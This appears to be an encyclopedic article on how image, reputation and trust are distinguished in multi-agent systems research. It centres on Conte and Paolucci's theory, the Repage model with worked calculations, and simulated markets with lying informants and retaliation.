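# Image, reputation and trust in multi-agent systems, and why their boundaries are disputed

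## What image, reputation and trust mean, and where the lines can be drawn

Researchers use the terms image, reputation and trust to describe how one agent in a multi-agent system assesses another before dealing with it. A multi-agent system is a collection of computer programs, or agents, that each choose their own actions and affect one another as they pursue their own goals or those of their owners. Roughly, an agent's image of another is its own opinion of it, reputation is what is said about that other agent, and trust has to do with depending on it. Researchers agree on about this much but draw the exact boundaries in different places, and many models store one number to represent more than one of the three.

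### Why agents have to judge one another

A firm that writes every agent in a system can program them all to cooperate, but in an open system no one writes all the agents. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, describe networks in which agents belong to different owners with different aims and can join or leave at any time. In one of their examples, a seller delivers shoddy goods, leaves as soon as it has the money and later rejoins under a new identity, unpunished. Good rules of exchange remove part of the problem. Another of their examples is an auction with openly called bids, which keeps the auctioneer from tampering with the bids but does not make the bidders reveal what the goods are worth to them. Each agent has to judge for itself, on incomplete information, whatever the rules do not settle.

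*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes dependence on an autonomous agent as a gamble, because the dependent agent can wait for the outcome it needs or look elsewhere, but cannot demand anything. Traders have long faced this gamble. Online buyers learn the quality of the goods only after paying, and Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, compare them to medieval Mediterranean merchants, who had the same difficulty. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that when only the sellers know what they are selling, honest sellers and good products can disappear from the market.

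Organisations that deploy agents built on language models now face this problem in practice. Some of these agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs them all, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent that buys a plane ticket for its owner and ought to know the seller's reputation. Most such systems keep no record of how anyone behaved in earlier interactions.

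Suppose a buyer has ordered from the same seller five times, and the goods arrived every time. The buyer then hears that people say the seller cheats. Now the seller has something the buyer wants and asks for payment in advance. The buyer is the evaluator and the seller is the target. A social evaluation is a judgement that a target is good or bad in some role. The role matters because an honest seller may be an unreliable source of information about other sellers. If the buyer is a program, its "beliefs" are stored statements or numbers that it consults when it chooses.

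### Two ways to separate image from reputation

One way to sort the buyer's information is to separate what it learnt from its own five orders from what it heard from others. Rens, Nayak and Meyer (2018), in *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network*, reserve "image" for personal experience and "reputation" for opinions that have spread through the network, and treat trust as distinct from both. Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define reputation as a valuation of an agent's behaviour that one agent communicates to another, who has not seen the behaviour first hand. They add that the valuation may change each time someone passes it on, so one opinion can become several different reputations along different routes. Ramchurn and colleagues also divide information by source, but in their survey "trust" comes from direct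 interactions and "reputation" mainly from elsewhere. They make this split only for ease of exposition and do not recommend that others adopt it.

The other way is by the content of the buyer's beliefs. In *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006), a computer model built on a theory by Conte and Paolucci, image is an evaluation that the evaluator holds to be true, and reputation is a belief about what people say of the target. A belief about what others believe or say is a meta-belief, and an agent can hold one without agreeing with them. The paper's example is a speaker who says, "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater".

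Crossing the two criteria gives four cases.

| | Content: the seller is honest or dishonest | Content: people call the seller honest or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the buyer's own experience | Five orders arrived as promised, and the buyer believes that the seller is honest. | While collecting an order, the buyer sees other customers refuse to pay this seller in advance, and infers that the seller has a bad name. |
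| Source: other agents | A friend reports that the seller cheated her. The buyer accepts this and now believes that the seller is dishonest. | The buyer hears that people say the seller cheats. It remembers the talk without believing it. |

Nobody disputes that the five good orders produce an image, or that the unbelieved rumour is a matter of reputation, but authors disagree about the friend's report. If content decides, the report produces an image, because the buyer now believes that the seller cheats, just as it would if it had lost its own money. If source decides, it does not, because the buyer's own dealings with the seller have all gone well. Repage classifies by content. It builds images from the outcomes of an agent's own deals and from opinions that informants communicate as their own, weighted by how reliable the informants seem. ReGreT, an older model that Sabater and colleagues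 compare with Repage, treats the same report as reputation because it came from an informant. A program of the ReGreT type therefore keeps the five good orders and the friend's complaint separate until it combines them into a verdict, whereas Repage combines them in the image and leaves out talk that the agent has not endorsed.

The customers who refuse to prepay are harder to classify. Although no one has told the buyer anything, what it has learnt concerns other people's opinion of the seller. This observation falls outside "own experience" if the phrase covers only the buyer's dealings with the seller, but if it covers anything the buyer sees for itself, evidence of the seller's bad reputation counts as image. Rens and colleagues list watching how others treat an agent among the ways to form an opinion of it. They also warn that the treatment is ambiguous, since one agent may treat another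 badly because of the other's reputation or because it is itself a bad agent.

Some definitions take one term from each criterion. Giardini and colleagues describe image as resting on direct experience or observation, which is a matter of source, and reputation as involving a meta-belief, which is a matter of content. Read strictly, that pair leaves the friend's report without a name. The buyer did not get it from experience, and what it now holds is a plain belief about the seller. (The same chapter also defines image more broadly, as a set of evaluative beliefs about a target, and on that definition the report fits.)

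The word "reputation" is also ambiguous between what a group thinks and what it says. Staab and Muller (2012), in *MITRA*, a general scheme for comparing models, treat reputation as one agent's estimate of an opinion that a group might share. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls it a collective measure of trustworthiness based on ratings from members of a community. In lecture slides, Jøsang (2009) defines it as the average of everyone's confidence in the target, but adds that people who pass a reputation on do not necessarily adopt it. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If ten traders repeat that a seller cheats but none of them believes it, their average opinion of the seller is good even though what they say is bad. Sabater and colleagues use separate terms for what a group thinks and what it says. They call the converging opinions of identifiable agents a shared evaluation,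 which they count as a special case of image, and they keep "reputation" for what a group says when nobody can list exactly who says it.

Most agent systems other than Repage treat image and reputation as a single type of evaluation, according to *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (2011). The auction site eBay, as Ramchurn and colleagues describe it, sums ratings of +1 and −1 into one score for each trader. That score may be all a buyer needs to pick a seller. But a buyer that combined its five good orders and the rumour into one middling number could no longer report that it likes the seller and others do not.

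### Three things called trust

Whether to pay in advance is a question of trust, a word that also has several meanings. Staab and Muller distinguish a trust belief (an estimate of how reliable the other agent is), a trust intention (a willingness to depend on it) and a trust act (relying on it), which they say the literature often confuses.

In computer models, trust most often means an estimate of what another agent will do. Jøsang quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined it as the subjective probability that another individual will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. Bergstra and Burgess similarly treat it as one agent's expectation, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, that another will keep a promise. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Jøsang calls the estimate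 "reliability trust" and uses "decision trust" for both being willing to depend on someone and deciding to do so.

With some invented figures the buyer can show that the three come apart. Suppose the goods cost 100 in advance and are worth 125 to the buyer when they arrive. If the seller delivers, the buyer gains 25; if not, it loses 100. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance of delivery. Its expected gain from paying is

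25*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 125*p* − 100,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. After five good orders the buyer puts *p* at 0.95. The rumour then half convinces it, and *p* drops to 0.85. The expected gain shrinks from 18.75 to 6.25, but the buyer is still willing to pay, and pays. Only the estimate has moved.

Suppose the buyer's estimate stays at 0.85 but the seller runs out of stock, so no payment can take place. Meanwhile, the buyer loses money on other business and could not survive losing another 100. It is no longer willing to prepay, although prepaying would still be profitable on average. Its estimate and behaviour have not changed, since it was not paying anyone that week. Now suppose instead that the buyer's finances stay sound and new stock arrives, so it pays. Only its behaviour has changed, because it was just as confident and willing the day before, when there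 was nothing to buy.

Jøsang illustrates the gap between estimate and willingness with a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire with no other way out, while thinking no better of its strength. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust comes in degrees but the decision to rely on someone is yes or no, and that the threshold depends partly on how much risk a particular agent will accept. Staab and Muller observe that an agent may even rely on a partner it has a poor opinion of, to give that partner a chance to improve its behavior.

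Trust is clearly different from reputation, since a person can say, in Jøsang's example, "I trust you despite your bad reputation". How far it goes beyond image depends mostly on which meaning of trust an author picks. If trust is an estimate, and image is what the buyer believes about the seller's honesty, then the buyer's trust looks very much like its image with a probability attached. Trust as the willingness to rely on the seller, or as the act of relying, is clearly more than image, because it also depends on the stakes, the buyer's means and what else is on offer.

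### Where the words come from

Some of the confusion comes from other disciplines, which approach trust differently. In social psychology, Morton Deutsch wrote in 1958 that people trust when they act on an expectation and would lose more if it failed than they would gain if it came true. The buyer's prepayment fits this definition because the buyer could lose 100 and gain only 25. It would not fit if the goods were worth 300, and Castelfranchi and Falcone reject this restriction as arbitrary. Economics supplied the language of probability and risk, though Oliver Williamson held that the word "trust" adds nothing to those two concepts in commerce. Philosophers have tended to ask what kind of attitude trust is. In *The Many Facets of Trust*, Baratella, Amaral and colleagues describe it as counting on someone to act in a way that serves one's goals, and they think a satisfying account is still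 missing.

"Image" and "reputation" also have mixed origins. Giardini and colleagues recount that in management research, Gray and Balmer distinguished in 1998 between a company's image, the mental picture consumers have of it, and its reputation, which depends more on the company's communication and long-term strategy. This differs from both distinctions in the table. Online markets then turned reputation into a score that a central site computes from users' reports. Giardini and colleagues complain that designers of these markets treat trust and reputation as one phenomenon.

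Recent work on language models has not settled on a usage either. The prompt given to a model in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath et al., 2025) defined trust as one party's belief or expectation about another, and reputation as the collective belief of a group. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that varies with the context. In the buyer's case, trust is the estimate of 0.95 under the first definition, and something closer to the 0.8 threshold for that estimate under the second. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also applies its own distinction inconsistently, proposing strict limits for "low-trust" agents and light supervision for "high-reputation" ones, as if both terms referred to the same scale.

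It therefore helps to ask what "image" and "reputation" mean in any theory, model or experiment in this field, and whether "trust" means anything further. The buyer example gives a quick way to check the answers, by asking which term covers the friend's complaint, which covers a rumour the buyer does not believe, and whether "trust" means the estimate, the readiness to prepay or the payment.

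## Conte and Paolucci's theory and the Repage system: reputation as a belief about what is said

Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, developed the distinction by content in their 2002 book *Reputation in Artificial Societies*. According to Squazzoni's *Review of Conte, Rosaria and Paolucci, Mario*, they objected that game theorists had studied the "reputed agent", which gains or loses from its reputation, but had neglected the "reputing agent", which judges others and passes the judgements on. Repage, published in 2006, is a program for reputing agents.

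### From opinions to reputation

In the theory, an image is an evaluator's evaluative belief that a target is good or bad by some norm, standard or skill. Strictly, the target is good or bad for a particular goal, so a seller who is good for buying cheap wine may be bad for buying fine wine. Repage relaxes this requirement and ties each evaluation to a role, such as seller or informant.

The goal may belong to someone other than the evaluator. Conte and Paolucci therefore distinguish evaluators and targets from beneficiaries, the agents whose interests the target's behaviour affects. In Giardini and colleagues' example of afternoon television for children, the adults who look after the children are the evaluators, the writers and broadcasters are the targets, and the children are the beneficiaries. With a norm such as the ban on murder, everyone belongs to all three groups.

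Conte and Paolucci use the overlap between these groups to predict how accurate evaluations will be. They expect evaluations to be too kind when few beneficiaries are also targets, and too harsh when few beneficiaries are also evaluators. Pinyol, whose 2010 doctoral thesis restates the theory, reports that the European project eRep confirmed the predictions on online auctions, recommender systems, forums and social networks. On eBay, the people who rely on sellers' ratings are mostly buyers, so the theory predicts inflated ratings, and the ratings do lean heavily positive. But Sabater and colleagues offer another explanation, that traders who rate one another exchange courtesies.

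Reputation involves a fourth group, the third parties, who know of an evaluation and can pass it on whether or not they share it. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* gives the example "Silvio is considered an honest person". The evaluators are the people who think Silvio is honest, and the beneficiaries are the people to whom his honesty matters. The third parties repeat the sentence, though some of them may not believe he is honest.

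An agent arrives at a reputation in steps. If Ann, Ben and Carla each tell the buyer from the earlier example that they think the seller cheats, the buyer believes that three people it can name hold the same opinion. Sabater and colleagues call this a shared evaluation. If the three instead tell it that people say the seller cheats, the buyer has a shared voice, which is the belief that three people it can name would, if asked, report that such talk exists. The shared voice becomes a reputation when the buyer generalises from these three to the whole group. It then believes that most members would report the talk, but it can no longer list who they are.

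The difference between image and reputation is therefore not simply the difference between beliefs and meta-beliefs. A shared evaluation counts as a kind of image, but it is a belief about what other people believe, so Pinyol calls it a meta-belief.

The published definitions differ slightly over whether anyone has to believe the talk. In Pinyol's summary, a reputation needs at least one evaluator who holds the opinion, and third parties who believe that such evaluators exist. Sabater and colleagues require only that the evaluation circulates. If ten traders repeat a damaging rumour about a seller and nobody believes it, the seller has a bad reputation under Sabater and colleagues' definition but not under Pinyol's. Sabater and colleagues' definition fits the theory better, because the theory's central claim is that talk can spread without being believed.

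### What a speaker commits to

If Ann says "the seller cheats", she claims that the seller is dishonest, but if she says "people say the seller cheats", she claims only that people say so, which may be true even if the seller is honest. Sabater and colleagues conclude that a reputation can spread through a population even when most of its members think it undeserved. Pinyol adds that agents will state an image only when they are very sure of it, so reputations should circulate more than images.

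This low commitment makes false reputations easy to spread. Sabater and colleagues note that a competent liar should present a slander as a rumour, even as one the liar doubts. Hearers have little to check it against, because as a reputation spreads, it loses the details of who made the judgement, when, and on what grounds.

A speaker can report what others say without endorsing it. Conte and Paolucci assume that listeners then hold the speaker less responsible for what was said, but this doesn't necessarily follow. A wary buyer could record which acquaintances pass on rumours that prove false, and treat them the same way as people whose own opinions prove false.

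Commitment matters most for what the theory calls memetic decisions, which are about whether to pass an evaluation on, to whom and in what form. The buyer has to decide whether to tell the next customer about the seller, and whether to say "the seller cheats" or "people say so". Conte and Paolucci distinguish these decisions from epistemic ones, about what to believe, and pragmatic-strategic ones, about how to deal with the seller. The rumour calls for two epistemic decisions, whether to accept that the talk exists and whether to accept that the seller cheats. Whether to pay in advance is a pragmatic-strategic decision. The buyer may disbelieve the rumour, pay in advance and repeat the rumour anyway.

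The eRep project studied all three kinds of decision, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. But Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues (2012), in *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents*, observe that most computer models of reputation deal with epistemic decisions, and that designers have handled the others with ad hoc rules. The same is true of Repage, which computes images and reputations but does not determine what an agent does with them.

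The 2002 book contains simulations that bear on memetic decisions. Agents move about a ten-by-ten grid looking for food. Cheaters attack any eating agent that is no stronger than they are, while norm followers leave alone any agent eating its own food. In one version, norm followers remembered the cheaters they had met and retaliated against them. Squazzoni reports that this left the norm followers slightly worse off than before. When they also told one another who the cheaters were, they did as well as the cheaters, if the two groups were equal in number.

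Conte and Paolucci then added errors to the reputations that agents exchanged. False good reputations helped the cheaters considerably, while false bad reputations did little harm to the norm followers. They concluded that agents should pass on bad news even when unsure of it, but good news only when certain. That advice may not apply in a market, where a false rumour could drive away most of an honest seller's customers.

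However, these simulated agents did not have meta-beliefs. A norm follower accepted reports only from agents it believed were norm followers, and added the accused to its own list of cheaters. In the theory's terms, the agents were exchanging images. The simulations therefore support the claim that communication is valuable, but they do not test whether an agent benefits from keeping what it believes separate from what it has heard.

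### Does autonomy require the distinction?

Sabater and colleagues defend the separation with an argument about autonomy. No agent can try every seller, so agents have to exchange evaluations. If they passed on only their own opinions, information would soon stop circulating. If they adopted whatever they heard and repeated it as their own, they would lose their autonomy. An agent must therefore form both evaluations and meta-evaluations, keep the two apart, and only then decide whether to change its own opinion because of what it has heard. Sabater and colleagues call the tension between deciding for oneself and being open to others the paradox of sociality.

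The argument gives a good reason not to merge a report into one's own opinion as soon as it arrives. But an agent could also avoid that by keeping a log of who told it what. The buyer would store Ann's remark under her name, leave its own opinion of the seller unchanged, and decide later whether to believe her. It could even pass the remark on without endorsing it, by saying that it heard this from Ann, or leave out her name if naming her might expose her to the seller's anger. So far, the log meets all the argument's requirements without a separate notion of reputation.

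If the buyer logs "Ann: seller cheats" both when Ann gives her own opinion and when she repeats a rumour, it cannot later tell four people who each lost money from four people who heard the same story. It therefore has to record whether Ann was speaking for herself or reporting what people say. In the second case, her message is a claim about what is said, and if the buyer believes her, it holds a meta-belief, so the log works only because it already contains the distinction by content.

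The buyer does not need a separate running score for the seller's reputation. Whenever the question comes up, it can work out from the log whether there is talk about the seller and how widespread that talk seems. Keeping a score saves memory and effort, which may matter to an agent that hears thousands of remarks, but an agent without one is no less autonomous. The argument therefore supports labelling reports by what they assert, but it does not show that agents need two parallel sets of evaluations.

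### How Repage represents and combines evaluations

Repage keeps two parallel sets of evaluations. Its designers wanted evaluations that agents could plausibly talk about, and nobody says "people call Jane 0.234 good". Each evaluation therefore has five weights, for very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good, which add up to one. The weights (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) describe a target that is mostly very bad, while five weights of 0.2 carry no information.

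Sabater and colleagues treat the weights as fuzzy, so each gives the degree to which a label fits the target. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's *Cognitive Social Evaluations for Multi-Context BDI Agents* instead treats them as probabilities for the next deal, which requires defining each label. In its example, goods that score 20 or less out of 100 for quality count as very bad.

A sixth number, the strength, records how firmly the agent holds the evaluation. If the evaluation comes from the agent's own deal, the strength is proportional to the price paid. If it comes from a report, Repage reduces the strength according to the agent's opinion of the informant. It multiplies the informant's five weights by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results and divides by five. For an informant with weights (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0), this gives a factor of (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.8) / 5 = 0.48. The factor is only 0.8 for an informant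 rated entirely "very good" and zero for one rated entirely "very bad", so Repage disregards reports from known liars and does not infer the opposite of what they say.

To combine several evaluations, Repage multiplies them level by level. Let *vᵢₖ* be the weight that evaluation *i* gives to level *k*, and let *sᵢ* be its strength on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version that Pinyol gives, the combined weight for level *k* is

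*rₖ* = ∏ᵢ (*sᵢvᵢₖ* + (1 − *sᵢ*)/5) / Σⱼ ∏ᵢ (*sᵢvᵢⱼ* + (1 − *sᵢ*)/5).

The expression in brackets moves a weak evaluation towards the uninformative value of 0.2, which reduces its influence. The division makes the five results add up to one.

Suppose the buyer has placed only one order, which went very well, and gives this experience a strength of 0.5. A friend then says that the seller is very bad, and the buyer gives that opinion a strength of 0.25. For the order, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 at the level very good, and 0.5/5 = 0.1 at each of the other levels. The rest of the calculation follows.

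| | Very bad | Bad | Neutral | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own order, strength 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Friend's opinion, strength 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.175 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.514 |

The buyer still thinks the seller is probably very good, but much less clearly than if the friend had agreed, in which case the weight for very good would be 0.80.

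The strength of the result is (2/π) × arctan(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.41. It would be the same if the friend had praised the seller, because the formula adds the strengths whether or not the evaluations agree. It is also lower than the 0.5 that the buyer gave its own order, which is odd for a formula meant to reduce uncertainty as evidence accumulates. Pinyol mentions a later version in which disagreement lowers the strength.

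Multiplication makes sense when each evaluation is a separate piece of evidence about the seller, but it suits a summary of what people say less well. Suppose five people each report, with strength 0.5, that the seller is said to be 0.75 very bad and 0.25 bad. Combining the reports gives a reputation of about 0.98 very bad, harsher than anything the buyer heard. If all five got the story from the same disappointed customer, the extra confidence has no basis.

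### From contracts and messages to images and reputations

Repage arranges its stored items, called predicates, in levels. Small programs called detectors watch for new predicates and build higher-level ones from them. When a predicate changes, Repage recalculates everything that depends on it.

| Level | Own dealings | Opinions that others report | Talk that others report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract and its fulfilment | Communicated image | Communicated reputation |
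| 2 | Outcome | Report weighted by the informant's reliability | Report weighted by the informant's reliability |
| 3 | | Shared evaluation | Shared voice |
| 4 | Candidate image, then image | Candidate image, then image (the same one) | Candidate reputation, then reputation |

An outcome is the agent's judgement of how well the other side kept to the contract. A communicated image can be the informant's own opinion or one it attributes to someone else. A candidate becomes a full image or reputation once it is strong enough. At a fifth level, Repage records whether the agent's information about a target amounts to a certainty or a serious contradiction, which it calls a cognitive dissonance. An analyzer component then suggests ways to resolve the contradiction, such as asking more informants or trying a deal, and the agent's planner decides whether to act on the suggestion.

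Outcomes and shared evaluations both contribute to the image, as the distinction by content requires, so the friend's complaint counted in the calculation above. By default, Repage gives the agent's own experience more weight than reports, and bad news more weight than good, but designers can change these biases, for example when the agent is a poor judge of the goods.

For reputation, the source still matters. Pinyol and colleagues state that Repage computes reputations only from communicated reputations. It has no item for what the buyer learnt by watching other customers refuse to pay in advance. Pinyol also holds that reputation requires explicit communication. Reputation in Repage is therefore narrower than a belief about what people say, because the agent must also have acquired the belief by being told.

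The program departs from the theory in two other ways. In the theory, an agent loses track of the speakers when it moves from a shared voice to a reputation. In Repage, a candidate reputation only has to pass a threshold of strength, and its links to the original messages remain in memory. Sabater and colleagues present these links as an advantage, because an agent can use them to trace where a verdict came from. Repage is therefore rather like the buyer's log with summaries added.

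Repage's other departure from the theory concerns autonomy. Under the argument for keeping image and reputation apart, an agent should store other agents' evaluations separately and then decide whether to accept them. Repage does this with rumours, but when an informant states an opinion as its own, Repage weights the opinion by the informant's reliability and adds it to the image without a further decision. A designer could reply that setting the weights is the decision, but that reply would also justify the models that combine all reports in one score.

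### The two published situations

Sabater and colleagues ran Repage in two short scenarios to show how it behaves. In both, a buyer called ag-0 wants to know whether a seller called ag-T is any good.

In one scenario, an informant called ag-I tells the buyer that its image of the seller is very good. The buyer knows nothing about ag-I, so Repage uses a low default opinion of it as an informant, and the report produces only a slight leaning towards good. Six other agents then give their opinions of ag-I, three favourable and three unfavourable. These opinions are enough to form an image of ag-I as an informant, but not to reach a decision about the seller. The buyer tries a low-risk purchase, which goes perfectly, and the candidate image of the seller becomes a full, positive image.

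Repage now compares this image with what ag-I had said. Since they agree, it raises its opinion of ag-I, which strengthens ag-I's original report and improves the seller's image again. A threshold stops the loop after the first round, because later rounds would only repeat the effect of the first. Even the first round is partly circular, because Repage raises its opinion of ag-I for agreeing with an image that ag-I's own report helped to form. ReGreT, the older model that sorts by source, produces similar numbers in this scenario, but Repage keeps the intermediate steps for the agent to reason about.

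In the scenario titled "Image is not reputation", a buyer has formed a good image of a seller after a couple of successful purchases. Four informants then each report that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage stores both the good image and the bad reputation and does not treat the mismatch as a problem. ReGreT would combine the four reports with any opinions that informants had stated as their own.

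Repage does not compare the four reports with the buyer's good image of the seller, and the informants' standing does not change. The program therefore builds in the assumption that gossips bear less responsibility, at least for rumours about sellers. An informant that wants to damage a competitor can say "people call it a cheat" without risking its credibility if the competitor delivers. If the four informants had said "I think it cheats", their reports would have worsened the buyer's image of the seller, and each informant would have risked its credibility if it was wrong.

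The scenario stops before the buyer decides whether to order again. Sabater and colleagues leave that choice to the agent's planner. They also leave the comparison between agents that use Repage and agents that have only images to later experiments.

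## Simulated markets with lies and retaliation: does keeping reputation separate help?

Conte, Paolucci and the builders of Repage made that comparison over the next few years, in simulated markets where buyers look for good sellers. In some runs the buyers could share only their images. In others they could also pass on reputations. The theory predicts that buyers who can pass on reputations will find good sellers more easily, because they have a safe way to talk, but that false information will also spread more easily among them.

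### The predicted trade-off

Suppose the buyer tells another customer that the seller is excellent, and that customer's order goes badly. Even if the buyer was honest, the customer may conclude that the buyer lied and retaliate, perhaps by giving it bad advice the next time it asks. The theory assumes that listeners hold agents less responsible for rumours than for their own opinions, so this risk gives agents a reason to pass on rumours and keep their opinions to themselves.

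Under the theory, a market with images alone should therefore have little information in circulation, and retaliation should cancel some of the benefit of choosing partners well. Adding reputation should reduce retaliation and increase the amount of information, though some of it will be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner Selection with Lies and Retaliation* (Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues, 2008) used simulations to study this trade-off. According to Giardini and colleagues, the simulations showed that social knowledge soon stops circulating if agents pass on only their own evaluations.

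Fear of retaliation can also discourage lying, however, and a channel that protects honest speakers from retaliation protects liars too. Giardini (2012) argues in *Deterrence and transmission as mechanisms* that people avoid lying in gossip partly because they fear punishment and the loss of social ties.

### A market with fifteen buyers and a hundred sellers

*Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* collects the results of several simulations in which buyers used Repage. The simulated market has 15 buyers and 100 sellers. Each seller offers goods of a constant quality between 1 and 100 and has a fixed stock. When the stock runs out, the seller leaves and a similar one replaces it under a new identity, so the buyers have to start searching again. If stocks were unlimited, every buyer would eventually settle on a good seller and stop searching.

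In each turn, a buyer makes one purchase, sends one request for information and answers every request it receives. It can ask about a seller or about how good an informant another buyer is. A buyer working alone would need 100 turns to try every seller once, whereas 15 buyers could do it in seven if they never tried the same seller twice. But limited stock gives buyers a reason to keep good sellers secret. If a good seller has 30 items (an invented figure), a buyer that keeps the secret can buy from it for 30 turns, but the stock lasts only two turns if all 15 buyers know.

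It is therefore not obvious that even exchanging images helps. *Grounding Reputation Experiments. A Replication of a Simple Market with Image Exchange* (di Salvatore, Pinyol and colleagues, 2007) replicSates a simple market with this kind of exchange. How much the exchange helps should depend on how rare good sellers are. A buyer choosing at random needs two tries on average to find a good seller when half of them are good, so advice can save very little. If only one seller in fifty is good, the search takes fifty tries on average, and a single honest tip can save most of them.

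The main comparison in the Repage market was between buyers who exchanged only images and buyers who exchanged images and reputations.

| | Images only | Images and reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of purchases | Reaches the best level | Reaches the same level sooner |
| Good sellers discovered per turn | Rises and falls in wide waves | Steadier |
| "I don't know" answers over 100 turns | Increase quickly, then stay high | Begin to fall after some turns and end lower |

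Reputation therefore made the search faster and steadier, but in this comparison it did not improve the quality buyers eventually reached. The image-only market moves in waves because stocks are limited. Buyers find a good seller, buy until its stock runs out, then slowly search for another. The review shows these differences as curves and gives no figures for their size.

The fall in "I don't know" answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it follows from the rules. A buyer gives this answer when it has not formed a complete evaluation from either its own experience or what it has heard. A buyer without a settled opinion has nothing to say in the image-only market, but can still repeat a rumour in the other market. Whether the extra answers mean that buyers know more depends on how accurate the rumours are.

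The faster search could also come from getting more useful answers, rather than from keeping image and reputation apart. Suppose 60 of a buyer's 100 requests bring "I don't know" in the image-only market, but only 30 in the market with reputation. The buyer then gets 40 useful answers in the first market and 70 in the second. The extra 30 would probably help it find good sellers sooner, whatever they were called and however it stored them.

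### When more of the informants lie

In further runs, the experimenters varied the share of lying informants from 0 to 100% and measured the average quality of purchases once the market had settled. The market with reputation did better than the image-only market, but this advantage disappeared when liars made up about 60% of informants. Quality in the reputation market also depended more heavily on how many informants lied. Quattrociocchi, Paolucci and Conte (2009), in *On the effects of informational cheating on social evaluations*, likewise conclude that a substantial number of liars seriously reduces the quality that buyers achieve through reputation.

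The advantage below 60% is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which both markets settled at the same quality. The review does not explain the difference. *Reputation and Uncertainty Reduction*, by Quattrociocchi, Paolucci and Conte, also measures the average quality of goods and reports that a market with reputation tolerates more uncertainty in its information. This is compatible with the 60% result only if most informants are fairly honest.

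The review attributes the crossover to speed. With few liars, the truth spreads faster when reputations circulate, and with many liars falsehoods do. A small calculation shows how much of this pattern could come from the amount of information alone. Suppose honest informants are always right about whether a seller is good, liars always say the opposite, and the buyer believes the majority. If *h* is the share of honest informants, a single report is right with probability *h*, and the majority of five independent reports is right with probability

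*h*⁵ + 5*h*⁴(1 − *h*) + 10*h*³(1 − *h*)².

| Share of liars | One report is right | Majority of five reports is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% |

In the calculation, a buyer with more reports does better when liars are a minority and worse when they are a majority, and its success falls more steeply as their number grows. This is close to what happened in the Repage market, even though the buyer in the calculation has no notion of reputation. The crossover is at 50% in the calculation and 60% in the Repage market, perhaps because Repage buyers also learn from their own purchases and give less weight to informants they think poorly of.

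The steep decline also raises doubt about what the separation achieves. One reason to store a rumour apart from one's own opinion is to be able to ignore it. If the buyers had ignored misleading reputations, more lying should have harmed them little more than it harmed buyers without reputations. Evidently they acted on some of the false talk. Separate storage protects a buyer only if its rule for choosing sellers uses reputation selectively, according to whether it is likely to be reliable.

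These runs also leave out the deterrent effect of retaliation, because the experimenters set the share of liars and compared both markets at the same share. If more agents lie when the channel is safe, the fair comparison might be between an image-only market with 20% liars and a market with reputation and 65% liars. In the runs, reputation has an advantage when 20% of agents lie but not when 65% do. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much lying the threat of retaliation prevents, which can't be measured by comparing markets with equal shares of liars.

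Experiments suggest that people punish lying imprecisely. In the two trust-game studies of *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, participants tended to believe honest gossip more than dishonest gossip, and they treated gossipers better when they believed them to be honest. But gossipers who were in fact honest were not always treated better. Honest speakers therefore have some reason to fear a bad reception, as the theory assumes, but the theory overstates the risk to a convincing liar.

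People may also respond to unhelpful partners by withholding information instead of misleading them. In *Cooperation Through Communication*, Di Tosto (2009) had participants play a memory game in which they could send one another the positions and values of cards. Participants did not retaliate against uncooperative partners but tended to stop sending them messages. The messages were about cards, not people, so the parallel with gossip is loose. Still, in a market where buyers depend on advice, being cut off could be as harmful as being lied to.

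### Anonymous evaluations in an industrial district

A second series of simulations, called SOCRATE, examined the same question with firms instead of shoppers. Giardini, Di Tosto and Conte (2008) introduced the model in *A model for simulating reputation dynamics in industrial districts*. Firms trade goods and exchange evaluations of their suppliers, and in this version they form three layers. Leader firms sell the final product and buy from suppliers in the second layer, which buy raw materials from firms in the third. A firm wants a supplier of above-average quality, and after each purchase it records how the goods compared with that standard.

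Firms exchange evaluations only within their own layer. They cannot buy and ask for information at the same time, so a firm that asks for advice gives up the chance to test a supplier itself. A buyer in the Repage market, by contrast, can do both in every turn. Some of the information firms give is false.

In the image condition, firms attach their names to the evaluations they give, and a firm that receives false information can retaliate. In the reputation condition, firms pass on evaluations without revealing the source, so retaliation is impossible. At the same percentages of cheating, product quality was higher in the reputation condition. Under harsher competition for good suppliers, created by changing the number of firms in each layer, the district as a whole also earned higher profits in the reputation condition.

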